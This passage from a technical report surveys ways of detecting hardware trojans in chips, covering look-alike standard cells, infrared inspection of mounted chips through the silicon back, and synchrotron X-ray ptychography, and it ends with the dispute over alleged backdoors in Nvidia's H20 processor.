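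But vias are only part of a cell. Two cells with different functions must differ somewhere in their internal wiring, transistor gates or doping. Dorschel and colleagues report that the 40 nm pair looks identical throughout the images, but that other pairs with a score of 0 have subtle structural differences. They don't know whether an inspector could use these differences. At 65 nm, template matching beat their method on two of the ten closest pairs because the insulating trenches in the silicon looked different. Better images might reveal more such differences.

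Another option is to expose the lowest metal layer from the front. Dorschel and colleagues think this could separate some pairs whose functions are very different, but that it would show little or no difference between the XOR and XNOR at 90 nm. It would also cost more, and the software would have to compare complicated shapes instead of points.

Image quality also affected the results. The 28 nm photographs were so noisy that a simple brightness threshold no longer found the vias reliably. The more careful method took 20 hours on a laptop to extract that chip's vias, compared with 1 to 2.5 hours for each of the others.

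The evidence that smaller features make cells more alike is weaker, because it comes from one library per node. Dorschel and colleagues hypothesize that tighter packing forces the vias into a more regular pattern, and they predict that the problem will be worse at more advanced nodes. This is plausible, but the mean score hardly changes from 90 nm to 40 nm, and the 90 nm library has an indistinguishable pair while the 65 nm one has none. They also cite a study by Liu and others of a 55 nm library, which had many similar cells but no identical via patterns. How a library draws its cells evidently matters a good deal, so with only one library at 28 nm, nobody can tell how much of its low score is due to the node.

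### Leaving the look-alikes out

Designers can usually build the same logic in several ways, so most chips don't need every cell in the library. Dorschel and colleagues set their design software to avoid all nine cell types in the five indistinguishable pairs, then laid out the 28 nm processor again. The new layout was worse by only 0.013 per cent in area, 0.047 per cent in timing and 0.022 per cent in power.

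The designer has to exclude both cells in each pair. An attacker can still take an excluded cell from the foundry's library, but no cell in the design shares its via pattern, so the swap will show up in the photographs.

For this to work, the chip's designer must exclude the cells before manufacture, and so must suppliers of licensed blocks that arrive as finished layouts. To know which cells to exclude, the designer needs the via positions, either from the library's supplier or from a teardown of a chip that uses the library. The inspector then needs the trusted layout. Dorschel and colleagues also want companies that create cell libraries to make sure that no two cell types share a via pattern, which would spare each designer the work. A customer who buys a finished chip can do none of this and depends on the designer having excluded the cells.

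Even with this precaution, some of the most similar remaining pairs of cells at 28 nm differ by a single via, so the inspector still needs good photographs. A malicious foundry could also design a new cell to imitate a permitted one instead of taking a cell from the library.

Excluding cells does not help against doping changes either, because these changes leave the right cell in the right place. Dorschel and colleagues recommend adding electrical measurements, software tests and, where available, doping-sensitive imaging of selected areas.

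## Infrared inspection through the back of a mounted chip

Tearing down a chip to image it with an electron microscope destroys the chip. Infrared imaging gives a much blurrier picture, but it leaves the chip working and can be done while the chip is soldered to a circuit board.

### Why silicon lets infrared through

Silicon absorbs light when a photon has enough energy to free one of its electrons, which takes about 1.12 electronvolts (eV). A photon's energy in eV is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so the threshold is at

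1,240 / 1.12 ≈ 1,107 nm

Photons of red light at 650 nm carry 1.9 eV, and silicon absorbs them within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Photons with energies just above silicon's band gap mostly pass through, because an electron also needs momentum from a vibration of the crystal to absorb them. Silicon therefore starts to become transparent at about 1,000 nm, and at 1,050 nm a die a few tenths of a millimetre thick transmits much of the light.

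The sensor in an ordinary digital camera is also made of silicon, so it can't detect the wavelengths at which the die is most transparent. Between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, the die is transparent enough and the sensor still sensitive enough to take a picture.

Many chips are mounted face down on the board, with their wiring underneath and plain silicon on top. Infrared light from above passes through the silicon to the transistors and reflects off the contacts and the lowest metal layer. It shows little of the wiring beyond that layer.

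The wavelength also limits the detail. University of Florida's *Lecture 18 Optical Inspection Principle* (2021) gives the smallest separation a lens can resolve as

*R* ≈ *λ* / (2NA)

where *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air, NA is always below 1. A lens with an NA of 0.5 resolves about 1.05 micrometres (µm) at 1,050 nm, and even a good one with an NA of 0.8 resolves only about 0.66 µm.

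### A modified camera and a few LEDs

Huang (2023) showed that a mounted chip could be inspected cheaply through its back using infrared light. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer also known as bunnie, calls the method Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS). It is unrelated to the DARPA programme of the same name. Huang lit the back of the chip with LEDs at a wavelength of about 1,050 nm and photographed it with a digital camera lightly modified to let infrared reach the sensor.

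One of the dies was 3.9 mm wide, and the camera recorded it at 1.67 µm per pixel, or about 2,300 pixels across. A logic cell at the 28 nm node is about 0.8 µm tall, so one pixel would span about two rows of cells. At the density of the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues photographed, one pixel would cover about four cells.

Huang had to focus those first pictures by hand and choose the sharp ones from dozens of fuzzy ones. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a 2024 post on the blog bunniestudios, he describes an automated scanner that photographs a whole chip in minutes, at a few seconds per square millimetre. The electron microscope took about 36 hours for the 28 nm chip, which had less than one square millimetre of cells to check. In a talk at the 38C3 hacker congress in December 2024, Huang said the scanner cost about €5,000 and a manual version less than €300.

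The method works only on chips with a bare silicon back, preferably polished. A plastic package, film or paint blocks the view. Heavily doped silicon scatters too much light. Huang's slides list Intel and, with a question mark, the Chinese foundry SMIC as companies that use heavily doped silicon.

### What the picture shows

Large structures such as processor cores, memory blocks and connection pads are easy to count. Huang's example of an attack at this scale is a network chip with a small processor and a few kilobytes of memory added to record traffic. He estimates that the attack would cost less than $300,000 to set up, and comparing the chip with a picture of a clean one would expose it.

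How clearly logic cells show up depends on the process node. At 130 nm they appear as separate blobs, so an inspector has a reasonable chance of counting them all. At 22 nm a gate may be only a few pixels wide, and Huang says an inspector can use the image to set an upper limit on hidden logic of a couple of dozen flip-flops. The 22 nm chip in that comparison had a rough back, so a polished one should give a clearer image. The blobs also give some indication of gate type, but Huang warns that an attacker may be able to fake this.

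Memory falls in between. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang examines the memory blocks of a 22 nm chip. Single storage cells are too small to see, but each column of cells has a wide driver circuit at its edge, so the columns can be counted. Extra rows are harder. In one block with 32 columns, each four bits wide, one row holds

32 × 4 = 128 bits

which is enough for a copy of an AES key. An attacker using the foundry's standard memory designs would have to enlarge the row-selection circuitry, which should be noticeable. Someone inside the foundry could draw a custom row, and Huang calls detecting that "a coin toss", though he thinks it probable at 22 nm. The attacker would still need somewhere to put the logic that hides and uses the row.

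Changes to the upper wiring don't show at all, and neither do changes to doping.

### Using self-tests to cover the gaps

Huang proposes combining the pictures with the chip's own self-tests, especially its scan chains, which can check the small-scale wiring that infrared misses.

A self-test is vulnerable because the suspect circuit itself produces the results. A trojan could detect the test and supply correct answers until it ends. But it would need circuitry to track the test, as well as an unaltered copy of whatever logic the attacker had changed. Huang argues that infrared imaging can rule out that much extra circuitry, and so make the answers believable. Earlier papers that combined testing with imaging include *Golden Gates* (Shi, Vashistha and colleagues, 2019) and *Detecting Hardware Trojans Using Combined Self-Testing and Imaging* (Vashistha, Lu and colleagues, 2022).

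One of the attacks in Huang's talk shows why it is useful to combine infrared imaging with scan testing. Many cipher circuits pass data through the same scrambling logic repeatedly, 14 times for the strongest version of AES. By joining a few control wires, perhaps just by moving vias, an attacker could make all but two of those rounds irrelevant. Decryption would still reverse encryption, and the chip would take as long and use about as much power as before. An infrared image from the back would look normal because no gate has changed. A thorough scan test should still catch the change, because the rewired logic produces wrong outputs and the attacker has added nothing to correct them.

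The argument is much weaker for a trojan that can stay silent during the test. A scan test would almost certainly never set off the 64-bit trigger described earlier, so the trojan would have no answers to fake. That trigger takes about 440 transistors. A couple of dozen flip-flops, at 32 transistors each as in the random-number generator that Becker and colleagues studied, come to

24 × 32 = 768 transistors

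The whole trigger would therefore be smaller than the uncertainty in Huang's 22 nm picture. At 130 nm, the extra gates would probably be visible. Huang suggests running the scan test at high speed, which would help detect the added gates if they slowed a signal enough to cause an error.

Huang accepts that a simple scan test isn't enough at advanced nodes. For 22 nm, he suggests splitting the scan chain into several segments and feeding them unpredictable data, so that a trojan would need dozens of gates to fake the outputs. For the newest nodes, he thinks the test would have to force the attacker to add hundreds of gates. He hopes to prove mathematically how much logic an attacker could hide from a given test, but doesn't have a proof yet.

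The scheme also depends heavily on the manufacturer. Most manufacturers keep their test patterns secret, and many permanently disable the scan chains before selling the chip. Commercial chips often contain spare gates for late repairs, which an attacker could wire up without adding any cells. Huang proposes connecting those gates to the scan chain too, but only the designer can do that.

Finally, Huang assumes that both clean and altered versions of the chip are in circulation, so an inspector can obtain an image of a clean one for comparison. He treats a chip that is malicious by design as a separate problem. Apparently nobody has tested the method on a set of chips with hidden trojans, so it has no detection rate to compare with the 37 out of 40 that Puschner and colleagues achieved.

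### The chip checked and the chip used

Huang's best argument for infrared concerns when a chip is inspected. In software security, a "time of check versus time of use" flaw lets an attacker change something after it has passed inspection. Hardware has the same problem. A teardown destroys the chip it inspects, so it cannot clear a chip that will be used, and a chip sent to a laboratory for a nondestructive scan could be swapped on the way back. Huang points out that people trust couriers with hardware, though they would never accept software over an unprotected connection.

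With infrared, the owner can check the chip on its circuit board just before switching it on. Random teardowns can easily miss a few altered chips in a large delivery, but photographing every chip can find them if the alteration is large enough to show.

Infrared imaging and teardown would work well together. An inspector could photograph a few chips in infrared before tearing them down, then use the pictures of those that proved clean as the reference for the rest of the delivery. An attacker who altered only a few chips would have to make them look the same as the clean ones when imaged through the back.

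### A chip designed for inspection

Huang has since helped produce a chip with inspection in mind. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a small security processor that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes at 22 nm. Huang shared the cost by adding open-source processor cores to unused space on a chip that the company Crossbar was already developing. Crowd Supply, which sells an evaluation board for about $9, says the chip comes with a polished, exposed back to make infrared inspection easier.

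The code for every part that computes on data is public, so a buyer can compare it with the silicon. Huang did this for the memory and found that the number of blocks matched the code. Counting the blocks is useful because a few hidden kilobytes of memory would not change the size of the chip or noticeably affect its power use, and could be hidden from software behind a secret sequence.

Some parts remain closed, including the internal data bus, the USB circuitry and the voltage regulators. Huang describes them as effectively wires, since what goes in should come out unchanged, but concedes that this doesn't rule out a backdoor.

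### Sharper pictures from a laboratory

Silicon bends light strongly, and at a flat surface the steeply angled rays that carry the finest detail reflect back inside. A solid immersion lens, a silicon dome pressed against the back of the die, lets those rays out. The numerical aperture can then theoretically reach 3.5, and at 1,000 nm the formula gives

1,000 / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 143 nm

Adato, Uyar and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging*, put the practical resolution limit of such a lens at about 100 to 150 nm. When they simulated an image of a 45 nm circuit through it, they could not make out the individual wires, which can be as narrow as 65 nm. The lens also covers only a small area at a time. Scanning a square centimetre finely enough would require 10^10 to 10^12 measurements, which would take about three hours to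 12 days at a million per second.

Their alternative was to identify whole gates by colour. The metal wires in each type of gate reflect some infrared wavelengths more than others, and how much they reflect also depends on the light's polarisation, the direction in which its waves vibrate. About five measurements per gate distinguished six types with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. They estimated that imaging a square centimetre would take two to three minutes with an ordinary lens and roughly one pixel per gate.

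This was a simulation, and its accuracy was far too low to find a few swapped cells. On a chip with 1.47 million cells, an error rate of one in ten would produce about 147,000 mistakes. The electron-microscope images of the 28 nm chip produced 360 false alarms.

Some of the same researchers had proposed making the chip easier to inspect. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans using backside optical imaging of embedded watermarks*, Zhou, Adato and colleagues (2015) redesigned the filler cells to reflect infrared strongly, so that they form a bright pattern visible from the back. An attacker who replaced filler with logic would disturb the pattern. The designer has to make this change before manufacture, as with leaving out look-alike cells.

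Visible light gives finer detail than infrared, but according to the University of Florida lecture, the silicon must first be polished down to about 10 µm. Lasers can also show whether transistors are on or off, and *Trojan Awakener* (2021) uses this to look for dormant trojans, which power measurements can easily miss.

### Power wiring on the back

All these optical methods need a clear path through the silicon, which the newest manufacturing processes block. Chips traditionally carry both power and signals in metal layers on the front. Foundries are now moving the power wiring to the back, which leaves more room for signals but puts metal on both sides of the transistors.

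When a reader asked about this in 2024, Huang replied that his method doesn't work on such chips. He knew of no reliable way, apart from a form of X-ray imaging, to check that the most advanced ones had been built correctly. He suggested keeping secret keys on a separate, older chip that people can inspect. That would protect the keys, but it wouldn't show whether the main processor was sound.

Chip companies have run into the same obstacle when looking for manufacturing faults. In *Failure Analysis in the AI Era*, Chambers, a vice-president at Nvidia, shows an advanced graphics processor photographed through an immersion lens, then warns that backside metal and stacked dies will block this view: "No more optical access to the FETs" (the transistors). *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for TSMC's A16 process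 and uses heat to find faults instead. This method can reveal a defect that draws current, but a dormant trojan might give off almost no heat.

Backside power is only beginning to reach high-end processors, so the reader who questioned Huang was premature in believing that nearly all recent ones already had it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel's 18A process, which has backside power, is in production and that Samsung plans to add it at 2 nm. TSMC's first process with it is A16, and Li Jia's *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* reported in August 2026 that volume production was due to begin in the fourth quarter. The same month, 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* reported that Nvidia was expected to use A16, along with more stacking of dies, for its Feynman generation, due in the second half of 2028. Nvidia's earlier TSMC-made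 processors don't have power wiring on the back, so infrared can still reach their transistors wherever the silicon is exposed and no other die is in the way.

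## X-ray imaging at the Swiss Light Source

X-rays pass through metal as well as silicon, so power wiring on the back of a chip doesn't block them. Their wavelength can also be about 5,000 times shorter than that of the infrared light Huang uses, which in principle allows much finer detail. In 2024, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland published a three-dimensional image, with a resolution of 4 nm, of the transistors and wiring in a commercial 7 nm chip. But the image covered only a piece less than 5 micrometres (µm) across, which they had first cut out of the chip.

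### Why ordinary X-ray machines miss the transistors

An ordinary X-ray picture is a shadow cast by X-rays spreading out from a small spot. The solder and metal in the package absorb more of the X-rays than the plastic does. Each point in the spot casts its own slightly shifted shadow, so details much smaller than the spot blur together. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* that a smaller spot gives a sharper picture but emits fewer X-rays, so the exposure takes longer.

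Some machines rotate the sample and combine the X-ray shadows into a three-dimensional image, like a hospital CT scanner. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the resolution of commercial models as 300 nm to 1 µm. That is enough to find a cracked solder joint or an extra die in the package. But a whole logic cell at the 28 nm node is only about 0.8 µm tall, and the wires inside it are far narrower.

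X-ray lenses are usually zone plates, which are discs of fine concentric rings. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017) report in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching* that earlier chip images made with zone plates had a resolution of 30 to 40 nm. That is too coarse for the transistors in a modern chip.

### Replacing the lens with a calculation

Ptychography calculates an image of a chip from how it scatters X-rays, so lens quality no longer limits the detail. It needs coherent X-rays, whose waves stay in step like those in a laser beam. The usual source is a synchrotron, which accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and bends their path with magnets so that they emit X-rays. The Swiss Light Source is PSI's synchrotron.

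When coherent X-rays pass through a chip, the waves scattered by different wires overlap. Where they arrive in step, the detector records a bright spot, and where they cancel out, it records a dark one. Together the spots form a diffraction pattern. Lines a distance *d* apart scatter X-rays of wavelength *λ* at an angle of about

*θ* ≈ *λ*/*d*

so finer details scatter at wider angles. For the first scans of an Intel processor, Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, report a wavelength of 0.21 nm and a target resolution of 13 nm. PSI's resolution figures give half the spacing of the finest lines, so *d* is 26 nm:

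0.21/26 ≈ 0.008 radians

The detector was about 7 metres from the chip, so it had to catch X-rays landing nearly 6 cm from the centre of the beam.

A detector measures how strong the waves are but not their phase, meaning whether a crest or a trough is arriving, so many different structures could produce the same measured pattern. To narrow down the possibilities, the researchers move the chip in steps smaller than the width of the beam, so that neighbouring patterns come from overlapping areas. A computer starts with a guess at the structure, calculates the patterns it would produce, and adjusts the guess until the calculated patterns match all the measured ones.

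Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe (2021), in *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy*, describe an early scan of a 110 nm chip that PSI had designed itself. The beam was 10 µm wide, and the chip moved about 3.5 µm between exposures. An area of 500 by 290 µm therefore took

(500 × 290)/3.5² ≈ 11,800 exposures

and 70 minutes. Each point on the chip was in the beam about six times. The image had a resolution of 40 nm, but it was flat, with all the layers on top of one another, so nobody could follow a signal from one layer to the next.

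To separate the layers, the researchers turn the chip and repeat the scan at hundreds or thousands of angles. A via hidden behind a wire from one angle is visible from another, and a computer combines the views into a three-dimensional image.

### From a pillar to a flat chip

PSI and its partners have published three main results on commercial-grade chips:

| Year | Chip | Resolution | Part imaged | Scan time |
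|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 22 nm Intel processor | 14.6 nm | Pillar 10 µm wide | about 24 hours |
| 2019 | 16 nm logic chip, wide view | 500 nm | 300 µm square | 30 hours |
| 2019 | 16 nm logic chip, close view | 18.9 nm | Region 40 µm wide | 60 hours |
| 2024 | 7 nm commercial chip | 4 nm | Piece less than 5 µm wide | about 40 hours |

The team bought the Intel processor, a Pentium, in a shop for about $50. The X-rays could penetrate only about 30 µm, far less than the width of a die, so the team could not image the whole chip from the side and instead cut out a narrow pillar that the beam could cross from every side. *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (Robinson, 2017) reports that the image showed copper wires as narrow as about 45 nm. According to IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs*, the transistors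 were fairly blurry, and processing the data took about as long as collecting it.

The team also scanned a pillar from one of PSI's own 110 nm chips. This was a better test of inspection because they could compare the scan with the design file, and Robinson reports a perfect match at 35 nm resolution. They had no design file for the Intel chip. They could confirm that image by slicing the pillar and photographing it under an electron microscope, but they couldn't determine whether everything in the chip belonged there.

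Laminography removes the need for a pillar. The chip lies on a stage that turns it like a record on a turntable, while the beam comes in at a slant. In PSI's instrument, the angle between the beam and the turntable's axis is 61 degrees. The team polished the silicon of the 16 nm chip down to 20 µm, so the X-rays had to cross

20 µm / cos 61° ≈ 41 µm

of it, and this distance stayed the same as the chip turned.

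An inspector can scan a wide area coarsely, then zoom in on part of it. This works well for a known fault in a known place, but less well for a trojan, which could be anywhere. A coarse scan at 500 nm resolution would probably not reveal one extra cell.

The slanted beam never sees the chip edge-on, so some information about depth is missing. It also takes many views to build a good image. In *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits*, Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used 2,000 angles with about 200 exposures of 0.1 seconds at each:

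2,000 × 200 × 0.1 s = 40,000 s, or 11.1 hours

The full scan covered 26 by 38 µm of a 16 nm chip. Using only 125 of the angles would have cut the scan to 42 minutes, and Kang and colleagues trained a neural network to build the image from this smaller set. They fitted the network to the measurements from this one chip, without images of other chips, so it couldn't simply draw in what a normal chip looks like. It did, however, fill in unmeasured information with plausible structure. They compared the result with the full scan, but their numerical comparison excluded layers that were ambiguous in that scan. Before anyone relied on this method to look for trojans, they would have to test whether it ever fills in a missing via or smooths away an extra one.

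### Has anyone looked for a trojan this way?

The closest thing to a trojan search seems to be a small test on the 16 nm chip. Levi and Aeppli describe putting a small flaw into the design file for the wiring layer nearest the silicon. When they compared the altered file with the X-ray image, the flaw was immediately obvious. Moos also altered the design files in the 2023 electron-microscope experiment, but with 40 changes that a separate team had to find. A detection rate can't be calculated from a single flaw that the researchers inserted themselves. The X-ray work for DARPA's TRUST programme has no published detection rate either.

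X-ray images show every wiring layer, so a sharp enough image should reveal a cut wire or a moved via that photographs from the back would miss. They should also help distinguish look-alike cells whose vias match but whose internal wiring differs. They are much less promising for detecting changes to doping. A ptychographic image can distinguish copper from silicon by density, but replacing one silicon atom in 242 hardly changes the density.

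Dick James of TechInsights, a chip teardown company, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that the technique might be most useful for older chips with larger features. Many military and space systems still use such chips, and an inspector could compare an image of the whole chip with the original design to look for extra circuitry. His suggestion still makes sense even though resolution has since improved, because larger features also take much less time to scan.

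### Reaching 4 nm

After 2017, PSI's team spent years improving the equipment but gained only a nanometre or two of resolution. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* attributes this to a slight wobble in the beam, which the team inferred when shorter exposures produced sharper diffraction patterns. The wobble blurred long exposures, but short ones collected too little light.

Their solution, burst ptychography, was to take many short exposures at each position with a faster detector. An algorithm works out where the beam was during each exposure, groups the exposures with the same beam position, and adds up each group. The sums contain enough light to calculate an image without the blur. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) says the approach could also correct for other disturbances, such as those from a less stable microscope, and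 improve the resolution at other synchrotrons.

The researchers also had to deal with depth of field, the range of depths over which an image stays sharp. It shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 14.6 nm to 4 nm reduces it by a factor of

(14.6/4)² ≈ 13

Older reconstruction methods treat each view as a simple shadow, which fails when the sample is much thicker than the depth of field. The new method calculates how the X-rays spread as they travel through the sample and can handle samples up to ten times thicker than the depth of field.

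With both improvements, the team recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second. A resolution element is the smallest block of the image that the method can distinguish, here roughly a cube 4 nm on a side. In 40 hours, that comes to

14,000 × 40 × 3,600 ≈ 2 billion elements

2 billion × (4 nm)³ ≈ 130 µm³

This is about the volume of a cube 5 µm on a side. The speed is impressive for such fine detail, but imaging a chip this finely is still slow, because halving the width of each element means recording eight times as many in the same volume.

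### What "non-destructive" means

X-ray imaging is non-destructive in the sense that it doesn't consume the sample, so researchers can scan it again or examine it with another instrument. But the team used an ion beam to cut the 2024 sample out of its chip. They had prepared the 2017 samples in much the same way, and Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* described that preparation as destructive. Inspectors who cut a sample from a chip this way would have to infer the condition of the other chips in a delivery from the one they cut, just as they would after a teardown.

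Laminography leaves the chip in one piece, but the chip imaged in 2019 had lost its package and most of its silicon. Deng and colleagues warn that thinning a chip over a large area makes it fragile and harder to cool while it runs. To avoid thinning, they tried higher-energy X-rays, at 10,000 electronvolts, which penetrate further. At Argonne National Laboratory, they imaged a 65 nm test chip through its full 300 µm of silicon. Scratches on the back spoiled the image, so they polished away 60 µm and imaged the chip again.

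They had calculated that showing a piece of copper 20 nm thick through the remaining silicon would take about 840,000 photons per resolution element. Their beam delivered 2,600 photons per square nanometre, so the expected resolution was

√(840,000/2,600) ≈ 18 nm

The second image showed details smaller than 20 nm, but it was two-dimensional, and the chip had eight layers of copper wiring. A three-dimensional scan of an unthinned chip would be considerably harder, because a beam slanted at PSI's angle would cross twice as much silicon. If a fifth of the X-rays got through straight on, only a twenty-fifth would get through at the slant.

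Deng and colleagues wanted chips to keep working after imaging so that engineers could test them electrically. Radiation may prevent this even if nobody thins the chip. X-rays leave trapped charge in a chip's insulating layers, which changes the voltage at which its transistors switch. Silicon's absorption at this energy is about 33 square centimetres per gram, and each photon carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If the beam reached the circuit before the bulk silicon, the dose in the Argonne scan would have been roughly

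2.6 × 10¹⁷ photons/cm² × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ J × 33 cm²/g ≈ 14,000 J/g

or 14 million grays. Manufacturers commonly rate chips for spacecraft at around 1,000 grays. Chips can survive more than their rating, and the dose would be lower if the beam crossed the bulk silicon first, but nobody should assume that a chip would work normally after such a scan. Apparently no one has published electrical tests of a chip from before and after one.

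A chip's physical structure withstands X-ray exposure much better than its electrical behaviour does. Silicon and metal hold up well enough for scans at 4 nm, although Levi and Aeppli mention that too much exposure can deform a chip. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) propose using the regular structure of manufactured chips to collect less data and so reduce the dose. They describe imaging a chip while it runs as a future possibility.

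### An X-ray source inside an electron microscope

Synchrotrons are large shared facilities, and a government may not want to take a sensitive chip to one in another country. NIST and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States have built an alternative that fits in an ordinary laboratory.

Nakamura and colleagues coated the back of a thinned chip with 100 nm of platinum and aimed an electron microscope's beam at it. The electrons produced X-rays from a spot in the platinum about 100 nm wide. This spot was only about 10 µm from the circuit, while the detector was 75 mm away, so the X-rays cast a shadow of each wire magnified about 7,300 times. A wire 160 nm wide casts a shadow more than a millimetre across.

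Some electrons pass through the platinum and produce X-rays elsewhere in the chip, which would blur the shadow, so the detector has to pick out X-rays with the energies typical of platinum. It consisted of 240 tiny superconducting sensors, cooled to about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. An X-ray photon warms a sensor slightly and raises its electrical resistance, and the size of the increase gives the photon's energy. The instrument showed 160 nm features in six layers of a 130 nm chip, but collecting the data took more than 200 hours.

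Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues (2022) planned a faster version in *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* and expected a speed-up of up to 60 times. Fonseca and colleagues then got a larger speed-up more simply, by replacing the cooled sensors with a commercial detector that had more than four million pixels and needed no such cooling. It couldn't sort X-rays by energy as precisely, but at this resolution most of them came from the platinum. In just over ten hours, it collected 40 times as many photons as the old detector had in 210 hours. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, and less than two hours of data would have given a similar image.

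This is far better than commercial X-ray machines, though still a long way behind the synchrotron. The scan covered about 1,200 µm³. Treating each resolution element as a cube 77 nm on a side, that is

1,200 × 10⁹ nm³ / (77 nm)³ ≈ 2.6 million elements

or about 70 per second over ten hours, compared with PSI's 14,000. Even a two-hour scan would reach only about 370 per second. The image was also less sharp in depth, because the chip could turn only a little inside the microscope.

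The chip doesn't survive this method either. Fonseca and colleagues used a sample that had only six circuit layers and 8.6 µm of silicon left. Szypryt and colleagues call the approach non-destructive because the measurement can be repeated, but acknowledge that the chip stops working during preparation. For now, the instrument is best suited to examining the wiring in samples of older chips. Fonseca and colleagues expect their next experiment to double the resolution, to about 40 nm.

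### Since the synchrotron's upgrade

PSI has since rebuilt the Swiss Light Source. *SLS-2*, a paper on the upgrade, predicted that the supply of coherent X-rays at the energies used for chips would increase about 40-fold. Physics Today calculated that this could in theory shorten the 40-hour scan to one hour.

Holler's January 2026 conference abstract, *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, describes new optics for the beam and a fast shutter to cope with its higher power. For chips, Holler still cites the 4 nm image from before the upgrade, and apparently nobody has published a better one from the rebuilt source. In November, *BeST* (2026) tested a new reconstruction method at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg, on a 40 nm microcontroller that had been thinned from the back before scanning.

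Predictions for the technique have tended to be more optimistic than the results. Anthony Levi of the University of Southern California, who works with the PSI team, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that within a few years people would put in a chip and get out its circuit diagram. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm* (2024), Levi says there is no longer a real barrier to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service, given a few upgrades and more X-rays. A year later, Aidukas and colleagues, including Levi, wrote that such methods were still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. The 4 nm scan covers a piece about 5 µm across, and a square centimetre of chip contains four million pieces of that size, so scanning them all would take four million hours even at one hour each.

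## When the rival designed the chip: the Nvidia H20 dispute and treaty inspection

Even a perfect image won't expose a backdoor that the chip's own designer put in the source code, because the layout and every golden chip will contain it too. Sampling becomes easier, since an inspector needs only one chip, but it is hard to work out which of the chip's many functions doesn't belong.

### China's questions about the H20

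Nvidia developed the H20, an AI processor, for the Chinese market after the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips in late 2023. According to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, the Trump administration banned its sale in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports concern that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) says the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and "relevant proof materials".

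Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which gave two grounds for suspicion: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* describes as a bill, introduced that May, to require location tracking in AI chips under export restrictions.

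Neither ground is evidence about the H20 itself. If anything, the bill suggests that its sponsors didn't think the chips already had such a feature. A company can also have a mature technology without building it into a particular product.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. In August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that hackers could exploit a kill switch. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a good argument against building a backdoor, but it doesn't show that none exists. The post includes no layout, source code or test results for others to check.

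The regulator apparently published no teardown, measurement or other physical evidence. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), in the state-run China Daily, quotes experts on the damage to Nvidia if the risks were "validated". Chen's analysis for business clients, *For Nvidia*, interprets the summons as mainly a political signal to a Chinese audience and notes that the H20 had already been on sale in China. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the government required a security review and urged companies to buy Chinese processors in the meantime. The review's outcome does not seem to be public.

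Since then, trade policy has determined which Nvidia chips China can buy. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported that President Trump would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Nvidia had sold none to China by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). It later shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in a single quarter.

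On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia still had US approval for the shipments, as Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports. It stopped them during a dispute in Washington over whether it had complied with export rules. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a debate about keeping American chips out of China, whereas China's worry was about letting them in.

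The H20s in China are still running. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute estimates that existing H20 and H200 chips could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to 12 months. Whether any of them contains a backdoor has not been publicly settled.

### A tracker built from ordinary parts

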